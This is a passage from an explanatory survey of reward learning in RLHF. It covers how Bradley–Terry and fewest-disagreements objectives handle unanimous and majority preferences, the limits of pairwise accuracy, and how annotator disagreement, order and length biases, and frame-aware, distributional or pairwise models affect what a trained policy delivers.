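Pareto optimality can also fail with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for a reward that is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on its parameters. Their polynomial examples need more options as the degree rises. For any one set of options, a model flexible enough to score each option independently would satisfy Pareto optimality, as the Borda count does. The theorems show that failures can occur in constructed data, but they do not establish how often trained reward models reverse a unanimous preference.

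Hollender and Kraiczy also use conditions on the data to restore Pareto optimality for linear models. In their idealized setting, the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the two options in a comparison are always the same distance apart. If the distances vary, covering the directions evenly is not enough. A developer could equalize the distances by rescaling the difference between the two responses' features before computing the loss, but would still have to find or generate comparisons in every direction.

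Majority consistency fails even in this ideal setting, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. With two groups of annotators, it requires the fit to follow the larger group completely, so if one group's share falls from 51 to 49 percent, the fit switches entirely to the other group. The fewest-disagreements ranking switches just as abruptly in the two-frame data, and a developer may prefer a gradual transition.

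### The count under the same restriction

Minimizing the number of contradictions preserves unanimous preferences when every ranking is available. Ge and colleagues show that this is no longer guaranteed when the scores must be linear, a version they call the linear Kemeny rule after the voting rule described earlier.

Their example has six annotators and 20 options, and a ranking depends on the order of seven weights. All six annotators rank the first weight above the second. Five of the six rank the second above the third, five rank the third above the fourth, and so on around to the seventh above the first, with a different annotator dissenting each time. These seven comparisons form a circle, so any single set of weights must reverse at least one. The unanimous comparison decides the order of only one pair of options, while each of the others decides the order of three. Reversing the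 unanimous comparison contradicts 6 labels, and keeping the other six contradicts 3 labels each, for a total of 24, the smallest possible. Keeping the unanimous comparison means reversing one of the others, which contradicts 15 labels instead of 3, so the smallest total is then 30.

Because the scores must be linear, the ranking of the unanimous pair is tied to the ranking of the other options, so fitting with either objective can reverse that pair. This can happen with the logistic loss when the pair's two options have nearly the same features, and with the count when ranking the pair as labeled conflicts with groups of other pairs.

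| Method | Always respects unanimous preferences | Always returns the majority ranking when the model can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, free scores, equal comparisons | yes | no |
| Bradley–Terry, linear scores | no | no |
| The same, with even directions and equal distances | yes | no |
| Fewest disagreements, linear scores | no | yes |
| Loss on majority votes only, linear scores | no | yes |
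| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | yes | yes |

The last method in the table is Ge and colleagues' own proposal. It fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the option that beats the most others among those that a linear model can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This requires solving a series of small linear programs, which a computer can do quickly. However, if two groups of annotators each produce the same ranking separately, pooling them can produce a different one. The linear Kemeny rule avoids this because its totals for the two groups add up. Ge and colleagues describe their results as a way to compare methods and did not try to outperform existing reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach and reports an algorithm for linear rewards that violates both requirements less often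 than the Bradley–Terry fit, on synthetic and real preference data.

### What pairwise accuracy measures

Developers train reward models on the logistic loss but usually evaluate them by pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out labels on which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. This equals 1 minus the share of held-out labels the model contradicts. A developer who trains several models and keeps the most accurate therefore selects the one with the fewest contradicted labels, even though each model was trained to minimize the logistic loss.

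The Houtman–Maks index of the held-out labels therefore limits how accurate any assignment of scores can be. For the two-frame data the index is 0.3, so the maximum accuracy is 70 percent on labels in the same proportions. The logistic fit reaches 67 percent. The three-point gap comes from the choice of objective, so more training on the logistic loss would not close it.

The ceiling is often hard to find. If a data set has only two responses for each prompt and one label for each pair, scores chosen freely for each response can fit every label, so the index is zero even if the annotators were careless. A reward model can still contradict some of these labels because its scores depend on features it shares across prompts. To learn how much disagreement is unavoidable, a developer needs several labels for the same pair, or several responses to the same prompt.

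Accuracy on labels can also differ from accuracy about what is better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as agreement with a true reward, which a developer does not observe. Suppose one of the two frames reveals the person's true preference. The fewest-disagreements ranking puts all three pairs in the right order if that frame is A, but only one if it is B. The logistic fit gets two right in either case. The fewest-disagreements ranking matches more of the labels, 70 percent to 67, but whether it is better depends on how confident one is that the more common frame reveals the true preference.

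Results also depend on which responses the held-out labels compare. During RLHF the reward model scores whatever the chatbot currently produces, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead if those outputs differ from the benchmark's. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores were a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. When developers train a chatbot on the reward model's scores, it found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests models of individual users' preferences. It found that reward models' rankings on two other benchmarks had a rank correlation of at most 0.14 with how well the models worked in use, compared with 0.26 and 0.37 for its own benchmark.

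### Houtman–Maks in inverse reinforcement learning

The Houtman–Maks index itself appears in the related field of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies inverse reinforcement learning to radars that adapt their signals to what they are tracking. An observer, such as a drone, varies its movements and records how the radar responds. The observer can then treat the movements as prices and the responses as purchases, and use Afriat's theorem to test whether the radar maximizes some utility function within a budget.

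When the record fails the test, Krishnamurthy uses the index as a robustness margin, a measure of how close the record is to that of a utility maximizer. Like many economists, he reports the share of observations kept instead of the share discarded. A radar designer can use the same measures to build a radar that hides its purpose by choosing responses that make its behaviour look less consistent, though it would perform somewhat worse as a result.

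These data are choices from budgets, and Krishnamurthy does not apply the index to preference labels. Any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the same choices, so he argues that a single estimate is not useful and computes a set of utility functions. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry reward model gets one score per response, with meaningful distances between scores, only because the model assumes that those distances determine how often annotators disagree.

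## What a single fitted reward leaves out

After a developer fits a reward model to the labels, training adjusts the chatbot, or policy, to earn higher scores. Training uses only these scores, which leave out much of the information in the labels. Some of that information is lost because of how the developer fitted the scores, and some would be missing from any single score.

| What is missing | Where the loss arises |
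|---|---|
| Whether the contradicted labels share a frame | Having one score |
| The margin of each comparison | Counting disagreements removes it, and the logistic loss keeps a distorted version |
| Cycles | Having one score |
| Which frames and pairs the labels came from | Both objectives for frames, mainly the logistic loss for pairs |
| How badly the scores fit | Training the policy on the scores alone |

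### The pattern of the contradicted labels

In the two-frame data, the ranking with the fewest disagreements contradicts 90 labels, all of them from frame B. Neither this ranking nor the logistic scores can show that the disagreements all come from one frame, because each response has the same rank and score in both frames.

Which labels are wrong can affect the fit, even when the number of wrong labels stays the same. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's public data set of about 160,000 comparisons, trained small reward models on the altered data, and counted the test pairs that each model ranked differently from a model trained on the original labels. Reversing a random 30 percent of the labels changed the order of 20 percent of test pairs. Reversing the 30 percent with the widest score gaps changed 23 percent, while reversing the 30 percent with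 the narrowest gaps changed 40 percent, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them. Wu argues that annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close comparisons, so real errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

### Margins and hidden differences

A ranking drops the margins altogether. The logistic loss keeps them, but distorts them because the gaps between scores have to add up.

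Even a perfectly fitted margin can have more than one meaning. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of a label (the logarithm of one response's chance of winning divided by the other's) as

η + β · Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that an annotator would find after careful thought, β measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is any pull toward one response for other reasons, such as its position. A 55 percent majority has log odds of 0.2. If η is zero, that majority could come from a difference of 0.2 that annotators see clearly (β = 1) or a difference of 2 that they barely notice (β = 0.1). In the first case, it matters little which response the chatbot gives, but in the second, one response may contain a serious error that most annotators missed.

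Xing proves that comparison labels alone generally cannot separate the three terms. Other records such as response times may help. In one set of perceptual comparisons, response times carried information about how large the difference was, which the labels did not.

### Cycles

Score differences around a circle add up to zero, since the steps lead back to the starting score. Suppose annotators prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each 70 percent of the time. Each comparison has log odds of 0.85, and the three add up to 2.54 instead of zero, so no set of scores can match them all. The logistic fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Minimizing the count of disagreements again leaves three rankings tied. Both failures come from restricting each response to one score.

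Xing tested whether the log odds add up to zero in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The departure from zero was larger than sampling noise could explain, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit those votes exactly. But the sum can differ from zero even when every majority fits one ranking, as in the two-frame data, so this result does not show that majorities often form cycles. To measure actual cycles, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives less weight to cycles whose weakest majority is close to even.

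People with ordinary preferences can produce such sums if they pay uneven attention. In one of Xing's examples, the majority favours the better response in every pair. But the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the second-best response first, because annotators notice the difference between the second-best and the worst far more readily than the difference between the best and the worst.

### The sample of frames and pairs

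Both objectives depend on how often each frame occurred, but the mix of pairs matters mainly for the logistic fit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the average logistic loss is a constant that no scores can reduce, plus a weighted average of the distance between the actual and predicted share for each pair. Each pair's weight is how often annotators compared it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the weights do not affect the best scores. Otherwise, the pairs with the most labels get the closest fit, so extra choices from {x, y} could change the fitted order in the two-frame data.

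In the 70 percent cycle above, the mix of pairs would also determine which ranking has the fewest disagreements, because that ranking would reverse whichever pair had the fewest labels.

### Two records with the same scores

Compare the two-frame data with a second record of 100 choices from each pair, in which the Bradley–Terry model holds almost exactly:

| Comparison | Two-frame data | Second record | Predicted by the fit to either |
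|---|---|---|---|
| y over x | 45% | 63% | 63% |
| x over z | 55% | 73% | 73% |
| y over z | 100% | 82% | 82% |

Each option has the same number of wins in both records, so the logistic fit gives it the same score and the average loss per label is 0.57 in both. In the second record, no predictions could achieve a lower loss. In the two-frame record, predicting each pair separately would lower the loss to 0.46, and the 0.11 difference is the misfit that Pukdee and colleagues' second term measures. A developer who looked only at the final training loss could not tell the two records apart.

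The policy cannot reflect it either. During training, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original chatbot, multiplied by λ. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/λ). If the original chatbot gave x, y and z equally often, the best policy with a λ of 1 gives y 55 percent of the time, x 33 percent and z 12 percent. With a λ of 0.1, it gives y more than 99 percent of the time. These figures are the same for both records, although in one of them most choices between x and y went to x.

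Wu found a similar gap between a model's scores and the quality of what it picks. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained with different shares of reversed labels chose the best. When half the labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen responses no better than random ones. Yet the scores that the model trained on half-reversed labels gave its own choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Because the judge was itself a reward model, the result shows how far the choices departed from the original labels, and not necessarily from what people want.

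### What the policy delivers

A policy that simply maximizes the fewest-disagreements ranking of the two-frame data always gives x. To see what this is worth, let a response be worth 2 if it comes first in a frame, 1 if second and 0 if last:

| Response | Average if both frames count | Value in the worse frame | Value if only A counts | Value if only B counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
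| y | 1.45 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| z | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If both frames count, y is better on average and in the worse frame. It stays ahead on average as long as second place is worth more than 0.36. The logistic fit also ranks y first. When every pair is equally common, the fit ranks responses by total wins. If values are equally spaced, a response's value in each frame equals the number of responses it beats there, so the response with the most wins also has the highest average value.

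If frame B is a mistake, however, x is right, and a policy that gives y delivers half the value it could. A developer cannot tell from the labels alone which case holds. If the developer thinks that either frame B is a mistake or both frames count, x has the higher expected value once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 26 percent. If frame A is just as likely as frame B to be the mistake, y is better whatever the chance of a mistake.

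### How often annotators disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two data sets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. Not counting cases that involved only ties and slight preferences, they found conflicting preferences in about 39 percent of the 10,000 pairs in one set and 24 percent of the 12,000 in the other. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11 percent of pairs in the first set and 15 percent in the second.

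The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and looked for causes, allowing more than one for each pair. The amount of detail contributed to 38 and 44 percent of cases, and an ambiguous request to 20 and 22 percent. Errors in the responses, such as false claims, contributed to only 14 and 24 percent. This suggests that many dissenting labels reflect taste, and so are more like a second frame than scattered mistakes. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another.

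Much disagreement is also mild. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups agreed on 70 percent of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. On the rest, one group judged the pair a tie.

Individuals also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) brought ten participants back after three days to repeat 75 comparisons, and they preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate is uncertain. If every label were a choice between two responses with independent errors, 68 percent agreement would mean that one label in five was wrong. But if the person in the two-frame data saw each frame at random, she would agree with herself 67 percent of the time while always following the ranking for the frame she was in. A repeat test therefore can't be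 used to distinguish random errors from changes of frame unless the frame is recorded.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found cases where people seem to have had no preference to report. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a data set about harmful requests, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points when only the wording of the request changed.

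The less consistent annotators in that data set also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has few opportunities to contradict herself. Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors do not cancel out, but they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

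In another of Wu's experiments, 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 percent of the time. The page did not show the two responses side by side, and some explanations still matched the original choice, so the result is better evidence that participants remembered their choices poorly than that they had no preference.

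### Order and length

The order of presentation is the clearest example of a frame, because appearing first doesn't make a response better. In 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began listing equally rated answers in random order instead of by age. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change to measure the effect of order. Users were up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random.

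The effect seems smaller when annotators compare two chatbot responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1 percent difference between the two positions, which may be partly because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and some of these are much more sensitive to order. When *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reversed the order of each pair, its judges kept their verdict in only 64.8 percent of comparisons on average. But *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had judges rank five responses at a time and found little bias. The response in each position was ranked first between 17.9 and 22.4 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected if order had no effect.

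Length is harder to classify. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring the longer response matches about 57 percent of human labels in two data sets. This is better than chance, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the effect modest and finds that length alone cannot separate chosen from rejected responses. A preference for longer answers may be harmful in medical cases. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers were longer, but that Bradley–Terry preference was negatively associated with safety ratings.

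*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that readers often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them. Treating length as a frame can therefore remove a real preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two ways of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

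*One Bias After Another* (2026) has a narrower goal: only that length should not lead the reward model to prefer a wrong answer. For each mathematics question, it compares a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer. These answers can be judged correct or wrong independently of the labels, but most requests to a chatbot have no such independent standard.

### Reward accuracy and the trained policy

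*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tests whether a reward model that is more accurate on labels also trains a better policy. The researchers used one strong reward model in place of human preferences, so that the true reward was known, and trained other reward models on its labels. These models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the language model that the researchers later trained. For comparison, the researchers also shrank the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order.

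| Reward | Spread of scores (variance) | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on its responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward that ranked responses perfectly improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Training raises the probability of responses that score higher than the policy's other likely responses. If all the likely responses have almost the same score, each training step changes the policy little. A reward's ranking determines how many labels it contradicts, but how fast the policy learns also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

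After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the spread of scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. It correlated at 0.94 with the average of spread and accuracy. These figures come from a few rewards, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Accuracy matters more with longer training, because the policy may exploit a less accurate reward, which can lower the true reward. If a developer uses the reward only to pick the best of several finished responses, the gaps between scores do not matter, and a perfectly accurate reward always ranks the best response first.

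*RewardBench 2* lists eight strong reward models with accuracies from 55.5 to 68.5 percent. The chatbots trained on them scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on real benchmarks, and the one trained on the least accurate reward model scored highest. Differences this small between the chatbots could be due to chance, but they give a developer little reason to choose among good reward models by accuracy alone.

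### Recording the frame

The most direct remedy is to keep the frame in the data. To account for display order, *DIAL* (2026) adds one term, b, to the Bradley–Terry model of each language-model judge. If responses i and j have scores s_i and s_j, the log odds that i beats j are s_i − s_j + b when i appears first and s_i − s_j − b when it appears second. If a judge picks i 70 percent of the time in first place and 50 percent in second place, the score difference and b are both about 0.42. Without the order effect, i would win 60 percent of the time.

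One extra term is enough here because order shifts every comparison by the same amount. In the two-frame data, however, the frame moves x from first to last in the ranking, so the developer would need separate scores for each frame. The policy could then give x in frame A and y in frame B, if it receives the frame as an input. It would deliver a value of 2 every time if both frames count. If frame B is a mistake, it would average 1.55, less than always giving x, because it would follow the mistake 45 percent of the time.

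*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when the frame isn't recorded, developers need rankings of three or more responses to identify hidden types of annotator. Such rankings take longer to produce. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of comparisons as an easier check, but this would miss differences in how annotators understand "helpful" if each annotator is consistent.

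A developer can also change how people label. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trains participants to follow a chosen preference model and tries different wordings of the question. The labels can then fit the model better, but part of the improvement comes from telling annotators how to judge.

### Distributions and ensembles

A distributional reward model gives each response an average score and a variance, which is meant to be high when annotators disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues compared such a model with the standard Bradley–Terry fit. They also measured how well each picks out pairs on which annotators strongly conflict, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

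| Data set and model | Accuracy on labels | Detecting strong conflict |
|---|---|---|
| First set, Bradley–Terry | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| First set, distributional | 66.4% | 0.62 |
| Second set, Bradley–Terry | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Second set, distributional | 68.4% | 0.58 |

A small gap between Bradley–Terry scores thus did not indicate disagreement. The distributional model identified some disagreements without losing accuracy, but it missed many others. Training it requires several labels for each pair, and high variance does not show whether the cause is taste, error or framing.

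A developer can train an ensemble of several reward models and treat a response cautiously when their scores for it differ widely. This helps when labels are scarce and each model has made different errors. It helps little with the two-frame data, because with enough pooled labels every Bradley–Terry model in the ensemble would rank y first by the same margin.

### Comparing pairs without a score

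Some models take two responses and directly predict which one people prefer. They can represent cycles, and their margins need not add up. But they have to compare responses two at a time, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the work grows with the square of the number of responses. Scoring 64 responses individually takes 64 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 2,016.

The developer also needs a rule for turning comparisons into a policy. One approach is to set up a game between two policies and find a policy that no other beats more than half the time. In the 70 percent cycle, this policy gives each response one third of the time. In the two-frame data, x beats each alternative 55 percent of the time, so the policy always gives x. A pairwise model keeps the win margins but still pools data from both frames, so the user again gets nothing of value in frame B.

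### A set of rewards and a cautious choice

Several rewards can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which of these ambiguities matter for a given use. For instance, adding the same number to every score changes no choice, so a developer doesn't need to resolve that ambiguity, but the ambiguity between the two frames does change the choice.

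A developer can keep every reward that the stated assumptions allow and choose the response with the best worst case. If either frame could reveal the true preference, this rule picks y, because y is worth at least 1 in both frames, while x and z can be worth 0. If frame A reveals the true preference, y is worth 1 less than the best response. If the assumptions don't rule out any of the six rankings, every response comes last in at least one, and the rule cannot choose.

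### The case for one score

A chatbot has to respond to every prompt in some way, and users may like or dislike even a refusal or a request for clarification. A single score gives training a definite direction using few resources. Most pairs in Zhang and colleagues' data did not involve a clear conflict, and a single score may lose little information about those pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, such as when an annotator prefers one response in 75 percent of contexts, provided that the variation does not come from features such as wording or order.

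Avoiding a decision also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge scored responses covering several readings of an ambiguous request at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions at 6.94. They regard this as a bias in the judge, since both approaches can be right, but some users would also rather have an answer than a question.

In the two-frame data, suppose the chatbot asks the person which response she wants and then provides it. If both frames count, she gets a value of 2 minus the burden of answering the question, so asking beats always giving y only if that burden is below 0.55. If frame B is a mistake, it affects her answer too, and always giving x would serve her better than asking, even if answering were no burden.
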